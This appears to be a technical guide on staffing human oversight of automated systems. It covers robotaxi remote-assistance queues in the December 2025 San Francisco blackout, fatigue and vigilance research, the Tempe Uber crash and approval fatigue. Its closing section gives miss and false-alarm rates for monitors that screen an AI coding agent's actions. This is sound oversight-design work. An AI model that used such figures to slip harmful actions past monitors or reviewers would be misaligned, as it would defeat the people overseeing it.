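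In the benefits office the same thing happens over weeks. Suppose four caseworkers can review 67 proposals a day and usually receive 60. A change in the law raises that to 90 a day for ten working days. By then the backlog is 230 proposals, and a new one waits about three and a half days, which still fits within the fourteen-day time budget of the earlier example. But when the volume returns to 60 a day, the caseworkers can review only seven extra proposals a day, so clearing the backlog takes more than six weeks. A second change in that time would add to whatever backlog remained.

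### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the effects of several remedies during the tenfold surge. The second row is for 14 assistants, the number the control room would have at Waymo's published ratio. Times include the 40 seconds of handling.

| Response to the surge | Mean time to an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Six assistants and no other change | 55 minutes | 490 |
| 14 assistants | 17 minutes | 350 |
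| 38 assistants | 43 seconds | 34 |
| Six assistants, with requests cut to one per hour of driving | 7 minutes | 60 |
| Six assistants, with only 60 cars in service | 42 seconds | 3 |

Reserve staff solve the problem if there are enough of them and they start in time. More than doubling the staff to 14 still leaves over half the fleet stopped. People on call at home can't help in the first eight minutes unless they can log in from home, and they need current certificates for the kinds of requests that are waiting. A company with several centres can also move work between them, which helps more when one city has a blackout than when a storm covers a whole region.

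Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. It changes which cars wait, but not how many are stationary, because it adds no capacity. If one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance, a tram or a junction, there are 300 urgent requests an hour at the start of the surge, which is the load that six assistants handle on a normal day. If the assistants always take these first, an urgent request waits about 15 seconds on average, while the rest wait even longer than before. Triage depends on identifying which cars are in the way. A car can detect that it has stopped in a junction, but it may not detect an ambulance three cars behind it.

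Reducing the number of requests is the remedy that takes the least staff time. The software can learn to handle a situation without help, or one assistant's answer can apply to every car that reaches the same junction. However, each request exists because somebody once thought the car might be wrong. A deployer that removes the check should have evidence that the cars make the right choice without it, preferably from the conditions that produced the most requests. When one answer applies to many cars, a mistake in it also affects all of them.

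Taking cars out of service works well if it happens early, because a car that is already waiting in a junction for an answer cannot drive to a parking space. The control room should therefore act when the request rate rises, before response times lengthen. Zoox, for example, told the senator in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more assistants or moves work to another centre.

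### From seats to people

Erlang C gives the number of seats that must be filled at a given moment. To fill one seat day and night, a deployer needs

people per seat = 168 hours in a week ÷ productive hours per person per week

An assistant with a 40-hour weekly contract who loses 30% of that time to leave, breaks and training is available for 28 hours. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes six people (168 ÷ 28), and the control room's six seats take 36. Keeping 38 seats filled around the clock in case of a blackout would take 228 people, so deployers look for other ways to handle a surge.

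A 30% loss of working time is realistic. At the robotaxi company May Mobility, breaks take up 80 minutes of a shift of eight and a quarter hours, or about 16%, not counting holidays or training. Longer shifts change the number of people needed only slightly. Aurora's assistants work twelve-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, for an average of 42 hours. Four of them could cover one seat around the clock if no time were lost, but with a 30% loss it takes 5.7.

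Handovers also take time. Waymo gives 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as typical shifts. Each shift overlaps the next by an hour, so three people are present for a total of 27 hours to cover 24. Deployers need fewer staff if they leave some seats empty when demand is low. A seat needed for only twelve hours a day takes three people instead of six, provided demand really is low during the other twelve.

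### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They had worked in smaller outages.

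Waymo's fullest account is its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Traffic signals began to fail as early as noon, and the cars handled the failures for about five hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. Most of the service resumed the next day.

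*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. That afternoon, firefighters at the substation fire had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Later, at 5:14 p.m., the city sent out an ambulance, and a stationary Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

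Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted the company directly. At a hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait with the 30-second limit in state law, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

The dispatchers' 156 minutes of calls in five hours made an offered load of only about 0.5, even counting hold time as work. Two people who did nothing else could have answered nearly all of these calls immediately. Other callers probably used the hotline too, so it may have needed more staff than that. Still, reserving a few staff for emergency services would probably have helped a great deal, however long the queue of requests from the cars was.

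The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The timing is consistent with a queue that takes a long time to clear, although people may also have reported stationary cars late.

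#### How many cars stopped

Waymo's filing lists 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. A company spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The number of different cars that stopped is not public. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

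The number of cars that people had to retrieve has also been distorted. Waymo reported that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals, including cars that had parked out of the way. SFCTA instead wrote "at least 63". Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. The city found at least four such cases in its own records and thinks staff left many more unrecorded.

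These numbers are small compared with the more than 7,000 dark signals that Waymo says its cars crossed successfully. The software usually worked, and the weak point was the arrangement for the remaining cases, in which a car requested a person's input and nobody was free to give it.

#### What caused the delay

The filing omits the number of requests and the response times, so nobody outside the company can calculate the offered load that evening. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, told the commission that both figures were missing, as were the number of cars that stalled at junctions and the length of the stops. Without those lengths, Little's law gives only a minimum of 53 hours of stopped time, based on 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each.

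A rough calculation still shows how much the load depends on timing. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation that took 40 seconds. If the crossings had been spread evenly over the eleven hours, the confirmations would have kept about seven assistants busy at a time, a tenth of the 70 or so whom Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. If they had all fallen within a single hour, the load would have been 78 assistants, more than all those on duty. The true pattern lies somewhere in between, and the assistants also had to cover Waymo's other cities.

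A shortage of staff may not fully explain the delays. In the days after the blackout, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage alone would. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If ten cars are stopped in a line, the road stays blocked until the first gets an answer, but a system that treats each car as a separate case may answer the seventh before the first. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in robotaxi safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo's explanation, that a surge in requests produced a backlog, is compatible with both a staff shortage and poor sorting.

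Waymo also suspended the service late, almost an hour after the surge. Its incident manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips or pause the service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That is reasonable for one passenger, but each car still on the road could add requests to a queue that was already too long.

#### Waymo's fixes

Waymo has since made most of the changes that the calculation would suggest. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to send requests about dark signals, as the company's Chinmay Jain explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also introduced a form of triage and given its hotline staff more training.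 The company declined to tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

Removing the confirmations should prevent a repeat of this surge, but another event can cause a new one. San Francisco had gridlock again on 4 July 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, attributes the robotaxis' part in it to fireworks and to traffic jams that drained their batteries. Telling cars how to cross dark junctions would not solve either problem.

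California's April 2026 rules now let its motor vehicle department order a company to run fewer cars in an area. Companies must also report each immobilised vehicle and how long it stood, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so one that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and drives on once it gets an answer does not count. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops in December would have appeared in such reports.

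### Waymo's 70 assistants

By Waymo's February 2026 figures, about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Some readers take this ratio as a measure of how well the cars drive. According to a comment that Human Progress republished, so few people could cover the fleet only if the system handled the vast majority of situations without asking for help.

The ratio rules out the idea that people secretly drive the cars remotely, since one person can't drive 43 cars. It is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If a request took 40 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer 6,300 an hour, or one for about every four miles driven. The same staff would also fit a fleet with very different cars and safety margins, one that requested help once every 400 miles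 and kept most of its assistants idle in case of a surge.

The figure of 70 counts filled seats, meaning assistants on duty at one time, although The Voice of San Francisco described a "cadre" of about 70 assistants. At six people per seat, Waymo would employ roughly 420 to fill them. The 70 include the American team that deals with collisions and the police, and others who check whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Not all of them, therefore, could have answered a question about a junction. The 3,000 vehicles also include cars that were charging or parked.

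Comparisons between companies are also confusing because they often count different things. Guillaud cites a New York Times investigation that found about 1.5 workers per car at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Comparing that figure with one assistant on duty per 43 cars requires knowing which jobs it covers and how many of those workers were on duty at once.

Waymo repeated the figure of about 70 at the March hearing, and it remains the latest public figure. The service has grown a great deal since. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that it covered 13 metropolitan areas by September, and notes that the company does not publish exact fleet sizes. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, its highest total there so far. That is about 357,000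 a week in one state, compared with some 400,000 a week across the whole service in February.

More rides may not require proportionally more assistants. McNamara's letter states that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and a larger pool of assistants is more efficient. But with a bigger fleet in one city, a blackout can affect more cars at once. If the number of cars doubles and requests per car halve, the load on a normal day stays the same, but the load can still double in an emergency that confuses every car at once.

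## Planning shifts against fatigue and lost attention

An overseer can be on duty, connected and free, and still miss the problem. Attention fails in long monitoring work because people are short of sleep or working at hours when they would normally be asleep, have watched for too long without a break, or are watching for a problem that rarely occurs. These causes need different remedies, since a ten-minute break cannot make up for a lost night's sleep, and a well-rested caseworker can still overlook the one wrong proposal in two hundred.

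### Sleep loss and time of day

Alertness depends on how long a person has been awake and on the body clock. The pressure to sleep builds from the moment of waking. The body clock offsets it during the day but not at night, and most people are least alert between about 3 and 6 a.m. A remote assistant who gets up at 7 a.m. and works a typical Waymo night shift, from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., has been awake for 17 hours by midnight and 23 hours by the end of the shift.

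In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, gave them alcohol. After 17 hours awake, the participants did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe. After 24 hours, the equivalent was 0.10%.

The effects of short nights also accumulate. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. By the end, those on four or six hours performed like people who had gone one or two whole nights without sleep, but they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. An employer therefore can't rely on overseers to notice that they are too tired to work.

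Researchers often measure the effects of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a counter appears on a screen. They count lapses, usually defined as responses that take half a second or longer. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that even a three-minute version detects both partial and total sleep loss. But the test measures reaction speed, and a tired caseworker can press a button quickly and still misjudge a claim.

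Studies of workplace accidents and injuries support this. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled such studies in 2003 and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 36% higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. Much of the work studied was industrial, so the figures indicate the direction of the effect on overseers more reliably than its size.

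### Time spent watching

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory in the 1940s. He had Royal Air Force observers watch the hand of a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

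Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes, but even a half-hour watch includes much of the decline. About half of it typically comes within the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

People may report fewer signals for two reasons. They may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity, or they may want more evidence before they report one, which is a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory separates the two with

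sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a caseworker catches 90% of wrong proposals early in the day and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. That gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. By late afternoon the figures are 80% and 4.3%. The caseworker now misses twice as many errors, but d′ is still 2.56, while c has risen to 0.44. The ability to spot errors is intact, and the caseworker has only become more reluctant to reject.

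Researchers disagree about whether lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion explains the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. But many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms, so the false alarm rate has no room to fall. A stricter criterion then shows up only as fewer hits, which looks like lost sensitivity.

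Thomson and colleagues tested this objection by asking people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of other animals, which were similar enough to cause false alarms. When they compared responses to the two kinds of animal, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity no longer declined. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, or of moments when people stopped paying attention altogether, but they think it unwarranted to conclude that no vigilance task reduces sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause is still an open question after more than 75 years of research.

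### Whether the decline appears in real jobs

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who know that missing a signal will do no harm. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work. The wartime radar report found a decline but gave few details of its methods. A later study of 16 radar operators and a comparison of airport baggage screeners both found no decline.

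The fourth study covered 148 Norwegian radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, the number of cancers they found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or about 5%, and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. About 50 women were spared an unnecessary recall for every cancer no longer found, which is what would happen if the radiologists became stricter about whom to recall.

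Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The data came from a trial in which some pairs of experts read the same cases in opposite orders. Both experts in these pairs recalled fewer women as they went on, so the drop in recalls cannot be explained simply by easier cases coming last.

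The study is strong evidence against a universal 30-minute limit, but the work it examined differs from Mackworth's test. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a double jump of the clock hand lasted only a moment. The mammogram readers also chose their own pace and breaks.

Pace also mattered in airport screening. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work, after which they take a break or change tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at an airport in which 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The system inserted images of fictional weapons and other threats to measure what share the screeners caught. This share held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when bags came quickly.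 The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. However, screeners in the longer group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the trial provides less evidence about the last part of an hour.

A caseworker reading files resembles the mammogram readers, while a safety driver, who sits in a test vehicle ready to take control, resembles the radar operators. Remote assistants who answer one request at a time fall in between. They can look at a still image for as long as the time budget allows, but they lose control of the pace when requests surge. Deployers should therefore set the strictest limits on continuous watching in jobs where a signal can appear and disappear while the overseer isn't paying attention.

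### Missing what hardly ever happens

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%. Experts such as radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

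At the same miss rates, caseworkers in a benefits office would overlook 35 of 500 wrong proposals if half of an algorithm's 1,000 proposals were wrong, and 3 of 10 if only 1% were. Far fewer errors would get through with the better algorithm, but the caseworkers would catch 70% of its errors instead of 93%. A deployer that measured their catch rate while the algorithm was poor would therefore overestimate it after the algorithm improved.

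The usual explanation is that screeners adopt a stricter criterion. After many harmless bags, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before raising the alarm. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large criterion shift (effect size 1.80) but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, and an AI system's dangerous errors may be much rarer.

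Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They had participants search for a T among Ls 1,420 times and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether their minds had wandered. A T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. In most of the analyses of the 60 participants left after data checks, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. The participants worked at home on a dull task with little at stake, so their minds may have wandered more than a radiologist's would. If mind wandering is also the main cause of misses in real jobs, more varied work should help, but if the main cause is a stricter criterion for reporting a target, overseers need better information about what they miss.

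Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people learn after every case whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so they learn that targets are rare. A deployer would probably do better to show caseworkers the errors they let through than to send them a daily count of correct approvals.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the driver, the car and the company did.

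Before setting off, the driver had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It identified the emergency with 1.2 seconds left but was designed not to brake hard at that point. It relied on the driver instead, and alerted her about a second later. The driver had looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before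 the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. According to the board, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian and would have seen the phone.

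Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

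The board ruled out fatigue. The driver could have slept for seven hours the night before and for more than twelve the night before that. The board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the inadequate monitoring that sets in when a system seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The contributing causes the board listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

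A shorter shift would not have prevented this crash, because the car hit the pedestrian after only 39 minutes on public roads. Uber's rules at the time allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break required after four and a half. It later limited drivers to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Uber's other changes were more relevant. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, which would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated.

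### What breaks, rotation and second readers restore

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a phone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second pause every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

Breaks have less effect on performance when it has declined little. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), professional screeners in a simulated baggage task kept up their performance for an hour with or without breaks, but those who took breaks felt less distress. That is still a reason to schedule breaks, because distressed staff may leave. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the English mammogram readers went back to recalling more women but found no more cancers.

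Rotation means moving overseers to a different task instead of letting them rest. Europe's airport rule allows it, and it costs less than a break. However, there is less direct evidence for it, and it is unlikely to help if the new task is just as monotonous, such as watching a different wall of camera images.

A second reader can catch what the first one missed, provided they miss different things. If each misses 30% of wrong proposals independently, both miss 9%. If half of each person's misses come from files that would fool anyone, the beta-factor formula used earlier for network links puts the share both miss at 0.15 + 0.15² ≈ 17%. Two people can also influence each other, and at most of the English screening centres the second expert could see the first one's decision. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven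 remedies for rare-target misses, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

The order in which second readers work seems to matter little. In the English trial, they read the cases in reverse order so that each case would come early for one of the two readers, but this didn't improve cancer detection. Inserting known positive cases among the real ones is a cheaper substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each case.

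### Evidence on today's overseers

Remote assistants, safety drivers, drone crews and content moderators all monitor for long periods, but there appear to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how many problems they miss at different points in a shift. Robotaxi companies have disclosed shift lengths and breaks, but not the response times or mistakes that would show whether those schedules suit the work. Aurora's twelve-hour shifts, for example, could be safe if requests are few and staff sleep well, or dangerous in the last hours of a fourth consecutive night. The recent experiments on mind wandering and rare targets help explain how these workers might fail, but they can't give the failure rate in a particular control room, so each deployer has to measure its own.

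### Building the roster

The deployer should base the roster on the work at each seat, recording whether the overseer watches continuously, answers requests or reads files at their own pace, and how long a signal remains visible. If the control room adds a seat for watching a live map of all 600 cars to spot trouble that the cars do not report, that seat needs a limit on continuous watching. The six seats that answer requests mainly need regular breaks and enough staff at busy times.

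A limit is expensive if overseers rest for the remainder of the time. Filling one seat around the clock takes six people, as calculated earlier. With a limit, the number becomes

people per seat = 6 × 60 ÷ minutes of watching allowed per hour

| Pattern | Minutes of watching per hour | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| No extra limit | 60 | 6 |
| 40 minutes on, 10 off | 48 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes on, 10 off | 40 | 9 |
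| 30 minutes on, 30 off | 30 | 12 |

If each person may watch for only 30 minutes of each hour, a seat that needed six people needs twelve. Mackworth's figures suggest how much this could reduce misses. His observers missed about 24% of signals on average over two hours without a break. If half an hour's rest fully restores attention each time, misses stay at about 15%. The same twelve people could instead watch in pairs without these breaks. If each observer missed 24% of signals, both would miss about 6% if their misses were independent, or 13% if half of the misses had a shared cause. On these assumptions, pairing reduces misses at least as much as the breaks do, but both people still watch for hours, and each may come to rely on the other.

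Rotation can avoid much of the extra hiring. If the seven people on shift take 30-minute turns at the map and answer requests the rest of the time, each watches the map for half an hour in every three and a half. The control room then needs about six more people for the extra seat instead of twelve. All seven must hold the certificates for both jobs, and the rota must keep running during a surge, when a supervisor will be tempted to keep the same person at the map.

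People working night shifts need more protection from fatigue than those working days. The deployer can limit the number of night shifts in a row, give people a chance to nap before the first one, and leave enough time between shifts for a full night's sleep, meals and the journey home. An eight-hour gap leaves less than eight hours for sleep. Work that can wait, such as reviewing old cases, should move to the daytime. A second person can check the riskiest urgent decisions between 3 and 6 a.m. People on call at home should have time to wake up fully before they take their first request.

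A company with centres in different time zones can move night work to where it is day. When it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco, it is 11 a.m. in London. At the latencies Waymo reports, using a centre abroad adds about 0.2 seconds to a signal's round trip, which rarely matters for advice. Moving the work only helps if the company also keeps a local centre for the city's daytime, because otherwise the distant staff will work nights instead.

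At a handover, the outgoing overseer should name every stopped car, unanswered request and command that has not yet taken effect, and the incoming one should look at each before taking over. Staggering shift changes keeps some people on duty who know what has been happening. Handovers are best scheduled away from the usual peak in requests, with an overlap that lets the outgoing shift finish its difficult cases.

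Finally, the deployer has to compare the roster with the hours people actually work, including overtime and swapped shifts. Even accurate records don't cover what people do before a shift. On the day of the Tempe crash, the safety driver travelled over 100 miles to Tucson and the same distance back before starting work at 7:30 p.m. The NTSB found no evidence that the trip made her tired, but no roster would have shown it. Overseers therefore need to be able to report that they are unfit to work and still be paid. A month before the crash, Uber had told supervisors that tired drivers could go home without disciplinary consequences, but it had no fuller policy on fatigue. If too few rested people remain, the control room should take cars out of service, as it would in a surge.

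### Finding fatigue in the records

Request logs can show how answer times, interventions and mistakes change with hours on shift, but the same pattern can have several causes.

| Pattern late in a shift | Possible cause other than fatigue | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slower answers | Harder requests or a slower network | Compare similar requests, timed from when the image appears |
| A few very slow answers among normal ones | Interruptions or console faults | Check whether they cluster by person, console or hour |
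| Faster answers and fewer interventions | Practice, or fewer false alarms | Check how many known errors the overseer catches |
| More corrections by colleagues | Stricter colleagues on the next shift | Have the same people review early and late cases |

Faster work with fewer interventions is the hardest pattern to interpret. The English mammogram readers sped up and raised fewer false alarms without finding fewer cancers, but airport screeners under heavy load sped up and missed more threats. Only cases with a known right answer can show whether faster reviewers are missing more errors. A deployer needs about 200 known errors early in shifts and another 200 late in shifts to detect, with reasonable confidence, a fall from 90% to 80% in the share caught. A small benefits office would have to pool results from all its caseworkers over months to get that many.

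Analysts can also mistake the effect of time of day for the effect of time on shift. If every night shift starts at 9 p.m., its eighth hour always falls between 4 and 5 a.m., so they cannot tell from the records whether long hours or the body clock slowed people down. They can separate the two effects if start times vary.

Cameras that track the eyes and face can detect closed eyes or a long look away from the screen or road, but they cannot detect whether someone who is looking at the right place is thinking about it. Their warnings may also come too late. The board estimated that the driver in Tempe would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A chime after three seconds of looking down would have left her about one second to look up, see the pedestrian and brake. When she looked up unprompted, she took about a second just to begin steering.

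Bad lighting, glasses or an unusual posture can cause false alarms, and overseers who hear too many will stop taking them seriously. Constant filming also intrudes on staff, who may resist it or learn to keep their eyes on the screen while their minds wander. A camera is most useful when a supervisor reviews its warnings promptly and can relieve the overseer at once, which requires a spare person on the shift.

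## Limiting alerts and approval requests

Even rested overseers on well-planned shifts stop reading warnings or approval requests if they get too many. Researchers call this alert fatigue for warnings and approval fatigue for approval requests. It happens partly because people get tired, as the names suggest, and partly because they learn from experience that reading is rarely useful.

Suppose an AI agent asks an employee for permission 200 times a day, each request takes 30 seconds to read, and one in 1,000 is harmful. An employee who reads them all spends 100 minutes a day and finds about one harmful request per working week. Approving everything unread saves that time, and on about four days out of five nothing goes wrong. When a harmful request does get through, the damage may appear weeks later or in another department. Breaks can reverse the vigilance decrement, but they don't remove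 this incentive to approve requests unread.

In a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient. The study found no effect of workload by itself.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Software can pick out suspicious actions so that people don't have to read everything. How many of its flags are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them, or ten, are harmful. A flagging tool catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

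real flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 199.8

The overseer gets about 209 flags a day, of which under 5% point to harmful actions. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 10.5 hours, longer than one person's working day. The tool is fairly accurate, but there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags.

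Making the AI system safer makes each flag less likely to be real. If harmful actions fall to one a day, the overseer still gets about 201 flags a day, but fewer than one in 200 is real.

The deployer can also change the tool's threshold, meaning how suspicious an action must look before the tool flags it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for software that screens the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter set to block when in doubt wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Anthropic's software blocks actions instead of sending them to a person, but the table shows what would happen if an overseer reviewed its flags on the same 10,000 actions.

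| Setting | Flags per day | Share that are real | Review time | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 858 | 1.1% | 43 hours | 0.7 |
| Example tool above | 209 | 4.5% | 10.5 hours | 0.5 |
| Fast filter and slower check | 48 | 17% | 2.4 hours | 1.7 |

Adding the slower check saves about 40 hours of review a day and misses one more harmful action. That could be acceptable for changes to a test file but not for bank transfers, so a deployer may want different thresholds for different kinds of action. The miss rates are also uncertain. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

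The last column assumes that the overseer recognises every harmful action among the flags. If an overseer with 48 flags recognises only 90% of the harmful ones, they stop 7.5 of the day's ten harmful actions. A team reading 858 flags, 99% of them harmless, would have to recognise 80% of the harmful ones to stop as many. Below that rate, the more cautious setting stops fewer harmful actions even though it flags more of them.

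### Warnings in hospitals and security centres

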